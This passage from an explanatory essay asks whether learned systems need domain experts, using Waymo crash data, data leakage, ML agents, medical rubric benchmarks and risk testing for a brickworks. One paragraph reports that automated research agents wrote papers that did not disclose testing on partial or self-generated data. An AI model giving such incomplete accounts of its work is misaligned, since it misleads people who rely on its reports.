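Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without drivers in several US cities. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. The cars operate only in places and conditions the company has approved, which engineers call the operational design domain, so their safety record applies only within that domain.

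In September 2026 Waymo said that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the distance as 271 million miles and notes that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. By these figures, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

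Waymo chose the human benchmark for these figures, but an independent study by IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The advantage may not be the same everywhere, as the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception.

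Raw crash counts can make a system look less safe even when its crash rate is falling. Enrico (2026) explains in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. For example, if a company goes from 20 crashes in 5 million miles to 60 in 20 million, its rate drops from 4 to 3 per million miles.

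Some of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile may arise because its cars often drive empty. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, whereas an ordinary car always has a driver who could be hurt. Empty cars do not affect the comparison for pedestrian injuries or for all crashes, where Waymo also did better.

The distance is still too short to settle how often the cars kill people. US drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three per 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than that would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a death (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

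The network is only part of the heavily engineered system that achieved this record. Waymo announced in 2024 that its sixth-generation vehicles would have 13 cameras, four lidar units (which measure distances with laser light), six radars and microphones. Before opening a new area, the company maps its lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings in detail. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large learned model that plans the car's path and a separate onboard layer that checks the plan. Remote staff can also advise a car that cannot interpret a scene.

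The maps and hand-built parts can fail too. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo issued a recall the following month. It corrected the software, which had given the pole a low "damage score", and added the hard edge of the alley's roadway to its map.

An unfamiliar scene led to an earlier failure. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the mismatch between the directions of the two trucks caused the wrong prediction. The company tested a correction and had installed it throughout its fleet by 12 January.

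The second collision is more instructive because a mistake by one car was likely to recur in any other that met the same scene. Every car ran the same software, whereas human drivers vary. The correction also reached every car within weeks, but engineers could write it only after the first collisions had exposed the problem. A low average crash rate does not reveal how many such problems remain.

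### Missing reports and mixed causes

Failures are reported unevenly. US regulators require robotaxi companies to report crashes, while human drivers often settle minor bumps without telling the police, so robotaxis look worse in any comparison that does not correct for this. Reporting is even less complete in medicine, where a lack of bad news about a system may mean only that nobody has looked. Wong and colleagues observe that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Brant and colleagues believed that their 2025 study was the first large report on how any approved AI device for eye disease had performed in use, seven years after US regulators cleared the first one.

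Using a system can also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert will count as a false alarm. A hurricane forecast cannot change the storm's path, and everyone can see within days where the storm went. This makes the record of weather forecasts unusually trustworthy, at least for common kinds of storm.

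People are partly responsible for a learned system's good results as well as its bad ones. In Thailand, poor lighting and a referral rule made an accurate network inconvenient to use. In Sweden, radiologists made the final decisions, and at the National Hurricane Center specialists still issue the official forecast. A brickworks that hears of a forecasting system's success at another plant should therefore ask who was using it, because an experienced kiln operator may have been quietly ignoring its worst forecasts.

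## Where domain experts still enter the work

The claim that neural networks can learn any task without a domain expert implies that a team with no specialist in the field could choose what to predict, collect and label data, train a model, judge its outputs and notice its failures. General models can now do most of the training. They can also do part of the other work, but often only because specialists have already supplied a goal, examples or a standard for a good answer.

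### Choosing what to predict

Epic's first sepsis model did badly partly because the company had chosen a poor definition of what to predict. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer science researcher, describes an accounting job the researcher took on as a consultant, which seemed to require only reading text from scanned invoices. A general model can read the supplier's name, the date and the total. But the client's accounts also needed an internal supplier code, a property code and a ledger account, which almost never appear on an invoice because the supplier does not know how its customer keeps its books. Past records were also inconsistent, because different clerks coded similar invoices differently.

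An accountant could probably have explained this on the first day. The researcher worked it out only after a long time on the project, so a newcomer can sometimes replace a specialist, but more slowly. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often projects go wrong in this way.

Benchmarks seldom test whether a model can work out what the task is, because the prompt usually specifies it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring this. OpenAI built the benchmark from work tasks in 44 occupations, and each prompt contains the full context. The researchers acknowledge that people in real jobs often have to find out what the task is, and the models they tested did worse when given less context.

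Eldred (2019), in *AI and Domain Knowledge*, argued that companies that understood a problem would do better with AI than companies with the most advanced technology, which might not know the problem existed. One of his examples was Biota, which estimates the size of oil and gas deposits from the DNA of microbes living in them. Eldred's premise that AI could work only in narrow, stable fields is out of date, but his point about finding the problem has lasted better, since somebody has to know about a problem before giving it to any model.

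### Examples written by professionals

The brickworks can label its records by weighing the bricks, but legal advice and advertising copy have no such measurement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for a good result in work that, unlike programming, a computer cannot test, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports.

The article follows Katya, a writer who lost her work to ChatGPT and took a job training the same kind of model. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a full list of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started.

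Katya worked for Mercor, a start-up founded in 2023. It supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), and investors have valued it at $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They include cooks, osteopaths, lawyers and doctors (Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026)). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026.

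Prices and headcounts show that the companies with the strongest general models still think expert judgement is worth buying, but they don't measure how much this work improves the models.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models rather than specialists wrote the criteria for scoring answers to many medical and science questions, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. The researchers used the resulting scores to train smaller models. But the language models worked from reference answers in existing datasets, which the researchers used as a substitute for expert guidance.

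### Data leakage

Collecting data can also introduce data leakage, in which information about the right answers gets into a model's training data or inputs. The model then scores better in tests than it can in use. Suppose the kiln log records how many bricks inspectors threw away each hour. A network could forecast output very accurately from that number, but nobody has it when the forecast is due.

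Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage had affected 294 papers. They distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups.

| Problem | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test data are not separate from the training data | No test set; processing both sets together; choosing inputs using both sets; duplicate records | Copying rare cases to balance the data before splitting them, so that copies land in both sets |
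| The model has an input it should not have | One type, which varies with the problem | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| The test data do not represent the cases of interest | Test records older than the training records; related records in both sets; an unrepresentative sample | Testing a model for autism without the borderline cases |

A machine-learning engineer can keep test data separate from training data without knowing the field, but deciding whether an input is legitimate "requires domain knowledge", in Kapoor and Narayanan's words. To judge whether test data are representative, someone has to know how the data were collected and what the model is for.

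The count has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same two researchers, last updated in May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total is not an error rate, because it covers only fields where somebody looked. Even for those fields it is probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found the same problem in newer research, with leakage in 57% of the papers it examined on language models in computer security.

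Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all with complete public code and data, to see whether leakage had changed any conclusions. Four of the papers claimed that complex models, such as large collections of decision trees, did much better than logistic regression. The researchers found leakage in those four and none in the other eight. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

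The leakage in these four civil war papers is strong evidence that a complex model's surprising lead should be checked for leakage, but weaker evidence that the teams lacked domain experts. All four papers appeared in leading political science journals, and three of them contained a statistical mistake in how they filled in missing values. Only one used inputs that revealed the outcome, an error that knowledge of civil wars might have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a lack of expertise in both machine learning and the subject being studied, and recommend teams that combine the two.

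In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much different mistakes inflate a score. Roth analysed 2,047 data tables correctly, then repeated the analyses with one deliberate error at a time. Choosing between models by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of several random seeds raised it by 0.045. Rescaling all the data before splitting them, a standard textbook example of leakage, changed it by 0.005 at most.

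An engineer can avoid all of these errors without a specialist, which supports the no-expert version of the claim. But Roth did not test inputs that give away the answer, where field knowledge matters most. Averages can also hide bad cases. Filling in missing values resembles the processing steps that did almost no harm in Roth's tests, yet it helped produce a false result in three of the civil-war papers.

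Software can find some of these mistakes. *scicode-lint* (2026) presents a tool that searches scientific code for methodological bugs, including leakage, using patterns that a language model wrote. Such a tool can detect when a program processes the training and test data together. It would have more trouble with the column of rejected bricks, because the code may not show when the inspectors fill it in.

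### Training the model

The claim that no domain expert is needed is strongest at the training stage. Older automated machine learning tools tried many models and settings, but people had to define the range of options. Agents based on language models can write and test whole programs.

The standard test is MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one against the human entrants. AIDE, an early agent, used OpenAI's o1-preview and won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026). *Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 70.7% of competitions with the standard limit of 24 hours each, and 76.0% with 48 hours.

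Their agent starts by examining the data and listing what might limit performance. It then searches the web and research papers for remedies and gives each one a confidence score *b* between 0 and 1. To decide what to try next, it calculates

priority = b / (N + 1)

where *N* is the number of times it has already worked on that problem. A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 has a priority of only 0.2 if the agent has made three attempts at the problem. An untried problem whose best remedy has a confidence of 0.5 would come first. The agent changes one thing at a time, runs the new version, and keeps the change only if the score rises by a set amount. It then adjusts its confidence in the remedy.

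The agent worked on photographs, text, sound and tables without a specialist in each, but it depended on specialists' published work, which it found by searching. *MLEvolve* (2026) explains that each MLE-bench competition comes with a task description, data already divided into training and test sets, and a program that grades the answers. People had therefore chosen the target, collected the data and decided how to measure success. Inventing methods also seems harder than applying them, since the models in Epoch AI's test achieved only a small part of the gain from a recent human method.

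Results in medical imaging have been less consistent. *ReX-MLE* (December 2025) reported that three agents struggled with medical imaging challenges. The agents lacked the knowledge that winning human teams had used to prepare the scans, and sometimes submitted "confident but meaningless" results. In *AutoScientists* (May 2026), agents ranked above about 99% of the leaderboard at detecting cancer in tissue images, but above only 14% at predicting the progress of lung fibrosis and 5% at outlining the stomach and intestines in scans.

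By August, *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026) had reported that coding agents built competitive models for four medical imaging challenges with light human oversight. The three papers used different tasks, so comparing them does not show how quickly agents are improving. But a hospital should no longer assume that agents cannot build a good medical model, nor should it assume that success on one kind of scan will carry over to another.

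### Judging the outputs

Kaggle's grading programs compare each answer with a known result, but a medical question can have many acceptable answers. OpenAI's HealthBench therefore relies on physicians' judgement. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025)). For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that earn or lose points. A language model checks each answer against the rubric, so the physicians do not have to read every new model's answers.

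A general model can apply these criteria about as well as a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by doctors about whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as a grader, agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test questions might therefore reduce disagreement more than adding doctors would.

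Models have been worse than humans at writing the criteria for judging answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% when judging answers without a rubric and 57.8% with one it had written. Human-written rubrics gave models a further gain of about 26%, and the gain was similar for small models and frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) gives a more favourable figure of 92.7% for the consistency between a model's medical criteria and experts' on 100 cases. This was an easier test, because two criteria counted as consistent if they concerned the same aspect of an answer. The experts had also selected their criteria from a prepared set of candidates, and GPT-4.1 did the matching.

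People without specialist knowledge are not a good substitute for domain experts. *Rubricon* (2026) reassessed 367 criteria from a benchmark in finance, consulting and physics, and found that non-experts agreed with the experts 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Models can nevertheless do better than doctors on tests that doctors wrote. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. *MDIA* (2026) reports that physicians' answers score 0.437 out of 1, compared with 0.590 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The higher score could mean that the model gives better advice, or that it covers more of the points on the grading list.

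A high score doesn't rule out dangerous mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied answers written by o3 and inserted one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, into each copy. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and averaged the comparisons, counting 1 if the original scored higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if the faulty version scored higher. If the original scored higher in 30 of 100 comparisons, tied in 60 and scored lower in 10, the average would be 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

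The result for HealthBench was 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to chance. Ties were the most common outcome. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, although the clinicians agreed that these were serious. Rubrics worked best when a criterion mentioned the fact that was wrong, but nobody can list every possible wrong dose in advance.

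Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. This caught about 78% of a set of errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of the flagged claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the original answers. Until such checks are more reliable, a doctor has to look for errors that the rubric's writers did not foresee. The researchers recommend automated scoring only as an addition to clinical review.

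GDPval depends on experts even more directly. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, partly because the automatic grader cannot handle every task.

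In the 2025 GDPval test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models are much more capable, but test designers still need professionals to write harder tasks. In October 2026, *Joules-to-GDP* added 83 tasks from 36 more occupations. The median task would take an expert 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks.

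### Noticing failure

Some failures are easy to recognise once somebody examines the right evidence. In *Neural networks, explained*, Shane (2018) recounts how the dermatologist Roberto Novoa and his colleagues built a skin-cancer detector that had learned to look for rulers, because doctors had photographed the largest tumours beside them. An engineer could have understood this problem as well as a dermatologist. Other failures take more knowledge to recognise. In a search for planets around other stars, a network greatly reduced the number of candidates, but when people reviewed the ones it had picked, most turned out to be artefacts in the data.

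Agents that build models can also produce misleading reports about them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested systems that run experiments and write them up as scientific papers. Some of the papers did not disclose that the system had tested its method on only part of the data, or on data it had generated itself. An engineer could have detected this from the code and logs, but not a domain expert who read only the paper.

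For invoices, *Depth Over Breadth* proposes that the system handle routine cases and send uncertain ones to an accountant, whose corrections become new training data. This uses the accountant's time efficiently, but it misses errors the system makes with confidence. The agents in *ReX-MLE* often failed this way because they did not recognise when they lacked the knowledge they needed.

### Expertise in the design and expertise in the data

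Expertise built into a network's design has become much less important. SimpleFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 on single proteins without most of that model's specialised parts, and agents can now choose and tune a design for many kinds of data. Expertise has been harder to remove from work on the data, setting the goal and checking the results. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier warning about overconfidence applies mainly to these tasks, because a team with a better training method still has to decide what to predict.

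Automatic checks, such as those for software and formal proofs, reduce the need for experts the most. Even with these checks, people usually decide which problems are worth solving, and a program can pass every test without doing what its users need.

Experts' work can also be reused. A physician's criterion for HealthBench helps test later models, and a lawyer's examples may improve a model that thousands of firms use. A small company can therefore benefit from this expertise without hiring specialists. The claim that no domain expert is needed may appear true to that company, although the model's developer paid many experts.

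This shared expertise covers some occupations much better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that, across 29 public benchmarks, only 208 of 923 US occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The figure was 29 of 36 for computing and mathematics but 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells expert-written data, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. A model may also be good at work that no benchmark covers. But some knowledge exists only inside one organisation, such as which ledger account a company uses for repairs, or which of a kiln's sensors reads 20 degrees low. A general model can use that knowledge only if somebody at the company records it or gives the model a way to find it.

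## Deciding whether to use a learned system in a narrow domain

A company can decide whether to use a learned system without knowing whether neural networks can learn any task. It needs to know whether the system will do a specific job well enough under conditions the company can describe, and what will limit the damage when the system fails. Safety engineers ask the same questions about trucks and aircraft, starting with the conditions of use.

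### Operating conditions and acceptable risk

Engineers first state the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, as Waymo does for its taxis. For a network that forecasts a kiln's output, the domain might be temperatures from 900 to 1,050 °C, the clay currently in use, and sensors checked within the past month.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, describes the steps of traditional safety engineering. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, list the hazards in each, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. They then decide what risk society will accept, design the system to meet that limit, and check that it does. In Dietterich's example of a heavy truck on a motorway, the acceptable risk is one death in 10⁸ hours.

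Machine-learning teams usually start by gathering as much data as they can from many sources, often from people who collected it for another purpose, and then train on all of it. Dietterich objects that nothing in this procedure ensures that the data cover the conditions the system will operate in. The usual statistical guarantees hold only for inputs from the training distribution, so a system that operates mostly in conditions where training data were sparse can make arbitrarily large errors.

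Dietterich's remedy is to collect examples of every scenario deliberately, then check how the network behaves between them. For two neighbouring records x₁ and x₂, the check finds the largest gap between the network's output and a straight line:

max |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|, for α from 0 to 1

Suppose the network forecasts 9.0 tonnes at 950 °C and 9.6 at 1,000 °C, with the same fuel reading. The midpoint of these forecasts is 9.3, so a forecast of 11.0 at 975 °C would be 1.7 too high and deserve investigation. This check is a proposal, and Dietterich warns that the existing ways of calculating the gap may not work for large networks. The check also applies only between records, so it cannot help at 1,200 °C.

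Describing the domain can be hard. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, expects evidence that an AI system works safely within its declared operational domain. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) reports that defining that domain for the learned part of an aircraft system remains a key difficulty. For images and video, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) concludes that nobody can test the whole domain. The domain of a kiln with two readings is much simpler to describe, although someone still has to know that the description should include the type of clay.

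Dietterich points out that a general model has a defined operational design domain only when somebody applies it to a narrow task, so the buyer has to define one. How much effort to put into this depends on how much harm a failure could do. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) separates uses in which safety matters from uses in which a low average error is enough. A low average error is enough for a forecast used to schedule lorries, but not for a system that sets the burners.

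### How much testing can show that failures are rare

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. For Dietterich's truck, the figure is 300 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 trucks driving day and night about 34 years. Road testing therefore cannot establish a risk that low before a system goes into use.

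Two years of hourly records from the kiln with no failures, 17,520 in all, would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 5,800 hours if the hours were independent. They are not, because neighbouring hours share the same clay, weather and operator. If each day amounts to one trial, there are only 730 trials and the limit is about one failure in 240 days.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 1% of 30,000 clean hours were start-ups, the test included 300 start-up hours, and the limit for start-ups is 1 in 100. The test provides no limit for a clay that the factory has never used.

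### External validation and local testing

External validation means testing a model on data from places or organisations that supplied none of its training data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended this for medical devices, stating in its definition of test data that they should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024).

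Testing a system at outside sites can reveal large drops in performance, as it did for the first Epic sepsis model and about a quarter of the radiology algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed. But a system that succeeds at several outside sites may still fail at the next one, so a buyer also needs a local test. The safest local test is to record the system's outputs for a time without letting anyone act on them, so that staff responses cannot change the outcomes, and then compare the outputs with what happened.

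A local test needs enough of the cases that matter. Suppose a model detects about 80% of cracking episodes at the brickworks. Estimating that share from 200 episodes gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. If cracking occurs in 2% of hours, collecting 200 cases takes 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Old records can shorten the wait if they contain every input the model needs. If several trained copies perform equally well on ordinary records, a problem called underspecification, the factory should compare them on its most unusual hours.

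### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check each input for signs that it differs from the training data. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a classifier that identified freshwater insects to help measure pollution in streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, and the classifier reached about 90% accuracy on those kinds. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and samples from streams also contain leaves and rubbish. In 2011, a simple detector missed 20% of the new kinds and wrongly flagged 20% of the familiar ones when set to make both errors equally often. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until this problem was solved.

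One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure their distance from the nearest training examples. Another is to give the network a second task that it should fail on such inputs. Pomerleau, whose earlier network had relied on roadside grass to steer, trained a network to reconstruct the camera image as well as choose a steering angle, and took a poor reconstruction as a sign not to trust the steering.

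For deep image networks, a simpler method that uses the network's raw score for each class it knows has worked better than distance. The detector flags an image if its highest score is low. In a test with 80 familiar classes and 20 new ones, this method had an AUC of 0.72, while two distance methods applied to the network's internal values did no better than guessing. On other sets of images, with a more carefully trained classifier, its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

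According to Dietterich, these networks flag an object as unfamiliar when familiar features are missing, not when new ones are present. The network would accept a winged elephant as an elephant because it ignores the wings, but it might wrongly flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

These results date from 2022 or earlier. Dietterich said in a 2025 talk that large pretrained vision models have since brought major improvements, but that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. False alarms also remain a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that misses 20% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones will catch 8 of the 10 but also flag 198 familiar inputs, so only about 4% of its warnings will be right.

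The brickworks can do part of this job with a rule that rejects any temperature above 1,050 °C. A slightly better rule would also reject unusual combinations, such as high fuel with a low temperature. But no rule or detector that uses only these readings would detect a new clay that leaves them unchanged.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range that has a chosen probability of containing the true value. Suppose the brickworks sets aside 199 hours of data, called calibration cases, that it didn't use in training. It sorts the network's errors on these cases by size and, for a 90% range, takes the 180th smallest, say 0.6 tonnes. A forecast of 9.4 tonnes then becomes a range from 8.8 to 10.0 tonnes.

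If the next hour resembles the calibration hours, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 180 smallest is therefore 180/200, or 90%. This reasoning requires no knowledge of kilns and works for any model, however bad, because a worse model gets a wider range.

Its weakness is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, the order in which the cases arrived must carry no information, and a kiln that drifts over the months breaks that condition. The 90% is also an average over all kinds of hour. The range might contain the true output in 95% of steady hours but only 45% of start-up hours, which still averages 90% if start-ups make up a tenth of the hours:

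0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If the factory moves to shorter runs and start-ups make up half of all hours, the average falls to 70%. Calibrating separately on start-ups would fix this problem, but somebody has to realise that start-ups are different and collect enough data from them.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A system can send its least certain cases to a person and handle the rest itself. Suppose a network inspects 10,000 photographs of bricks and gets 300 wrong. It sends the 1,000 least certain to an inspector, who corrects 90% of the errors among them. If those 1,000 contain half of the network's errors, the inspector corrects 135, and the error rate falls from 3% to 1.65%. Of the 165 remaining errors, 150 are in photographs that the network classified with more confidence and nobody checked.

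The sensible cut-off for inspecting a brick depends on cost. If an inspection costs £0.50 and a cracked brick that reaches a customer costs £20, inspection saves money on average when the chance of an error exceeds 0.50/20, or 2.5%. This works only if the network's probabilities are reliable, which the factory has to test on its own bricks.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is the strongest evidence that dividing work in this way can succeed. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that the software could safely handle the low-risk cases alone.

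In the Thai eye clinics, a badly chosen rule for rejecting photographs sent patients on unnecessary journeys. Before a company sets its own cut-off for rejecting cases, it should therefore work out how many rejected cases its staff can review and how long each will wait.

### Monitoring and fallback

Monitoring after release can detect changes that no earlier test covered. It is easiest where the right answer is known soon after the prediction. Suppose the kiln forecasts normally miss by about 0.5 tonnes in either direction. If the hourly errors are independent, their average over a day typically varies by only 0.5/√24, or about 0.1 tonnes, so a new clay that lowers output by 0.4 tonnes would stand out within a day. Monitoring is harder in a hospital, which may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, and treatment may have changed the outcome by then.

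Dietterich recommends counting near misses as well as failures, since they can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm. Some near misses are hard to detect. In his example, a self-driving car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and it records that it kept this distance when a pedestrian jumps out of its way. To count this as a near miss, an observer has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. The brickworks could also miss a near miss if an operator overrides a bad recommendation without reporting it, so it should log every override and the reason for it.

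Monitoring limits harm only if the company has decided in advance what will make it stop using the system and what will replace it. The replacement might be the operator's own estimate or a simple average of similar hours. Another approach builds the simpler model into the network's output. *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article on the finance site Risk.net, describes a technique by Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg for pricing financial contracts. They first fit a smooth curve that follows the known behaviour of the price at extreme values. The network learns only the difference between the curve and the true price. The design forces that difference towards zero outside a chosen range, so the output follows the curve far from the training data.

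The three demonstrated the technique on a standard pricing model whose true values they could calculate exactly. Konikov's company had not yet added it to its production software at the time of the article. The technique works where the behaviour at the extremes is known, as it often is in finance. For the kiln, a curve that rises with temperature would be just as wrong at 1,200 °C as the network. To avoid that error, a kiln engineer would have to supply the fact that bricks slump at that temperature.

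### Adapting a general model or building a specialist one

Safeguards cost much the same whichever kind of model a company uses, so the choice between them depends mostly on the task.

| Consideration | Favours adapting a general model | Favours building a specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Few labelled examples, but inputs like those in public text, images or tables | Many examples of a kind that is rare in public data |
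| Cost of an error | Low, or a person reviews every result | High, so the company needs a fixed model that it can test over a stated range |
| Checking an answer | Quick and reliable, so the company can discard bad answers | Slow or expensive, so the first answer has to be right |
| Rate of change | Frequent changes that new instructions or a few examples can cover | A stable task that repays the cost of collecting data |

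These judgements come from comparisons in several fields, and no experiment has tested them together. The row on data has the best support. Pretrained models now lead on tables of ordinary measurements, but purpose-built networks remain far better at predicting protein structures from sequences.

A general model may well make fewer mistakes than a specialist one, so the row on the cost of errors does not mean that a model is safer merely because it is narrow. The advantage of a fixed model is that earlier test results still apply to it. A company that rents a general model has to repeat its local tests when the provider updates the model, but it can avoid this by downloading a general model and keeping one version.

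A company may not have to choose between a general model and a specialist one. A general model can write and tune a specialist model, as the agents in Kaggle competitions do, and the company can then test and keep the result. This suits the brickworks well, because a specialist model for a table of readings is small, cheap to run and easy to retrain when the clay changes.

### A decision for the brickworks

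The factory has good reason to use a learned system for hourly forecasts. It has 17,520 records, errors do little harm, and each forecast can be checked against the true figure within the hour. The factory could compare a pretrained table model, boosted trees and a simple average of similar hours, training each on the cooler hours and testing it on the hottest. A network that cannot beat the average isn't worth maintaining. A kiln engineer would still need to define the operating range, choose what "output" means, and check the columns for data leakage.

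Suppose that letting the system set the kiln's burners would save £50,000 of fuel a year, and that each ruined load costs £30,000. After a year's trial without a ruined load, the upper limit from the 3/n rule is about three a year, or £90,000 of losses. A second clean year would halve the limit to £45,000, just below the saving. This calculation treats every hour as independent and assumes that the kiln keeps running as it did in the trial, so the real uncertainty is greater. The factory could reduce the risk by having an operator approve the system's recommended settings and a separate device cut the fuel above a fixed temperature.

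Photographs of cracked bricks fall between these two cases. The factory has too few to train a large network from scratch, so it would do better to adapt a pretrained network and have an inspector check the bricks it classifies with low confidence, along with a random sample of the others to find high-confidence mistakes.

### What US and EU rules require

US rules on medical AI cover models that change after approval. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has exempted changes that follow a plan the agency has already authorised. The FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the 2024 version in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the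 methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, give examples of changes that a plan can and cannot cover. A manufacturer could use a plan to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction. It could extend a skin-lesion tool to other smartphones with good enough cameras, but not turn a tool for clinicians into one for patients. Plans should also describe how the device will be monitored in use and when it should return to an earlier version. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may break the law on medical devices.

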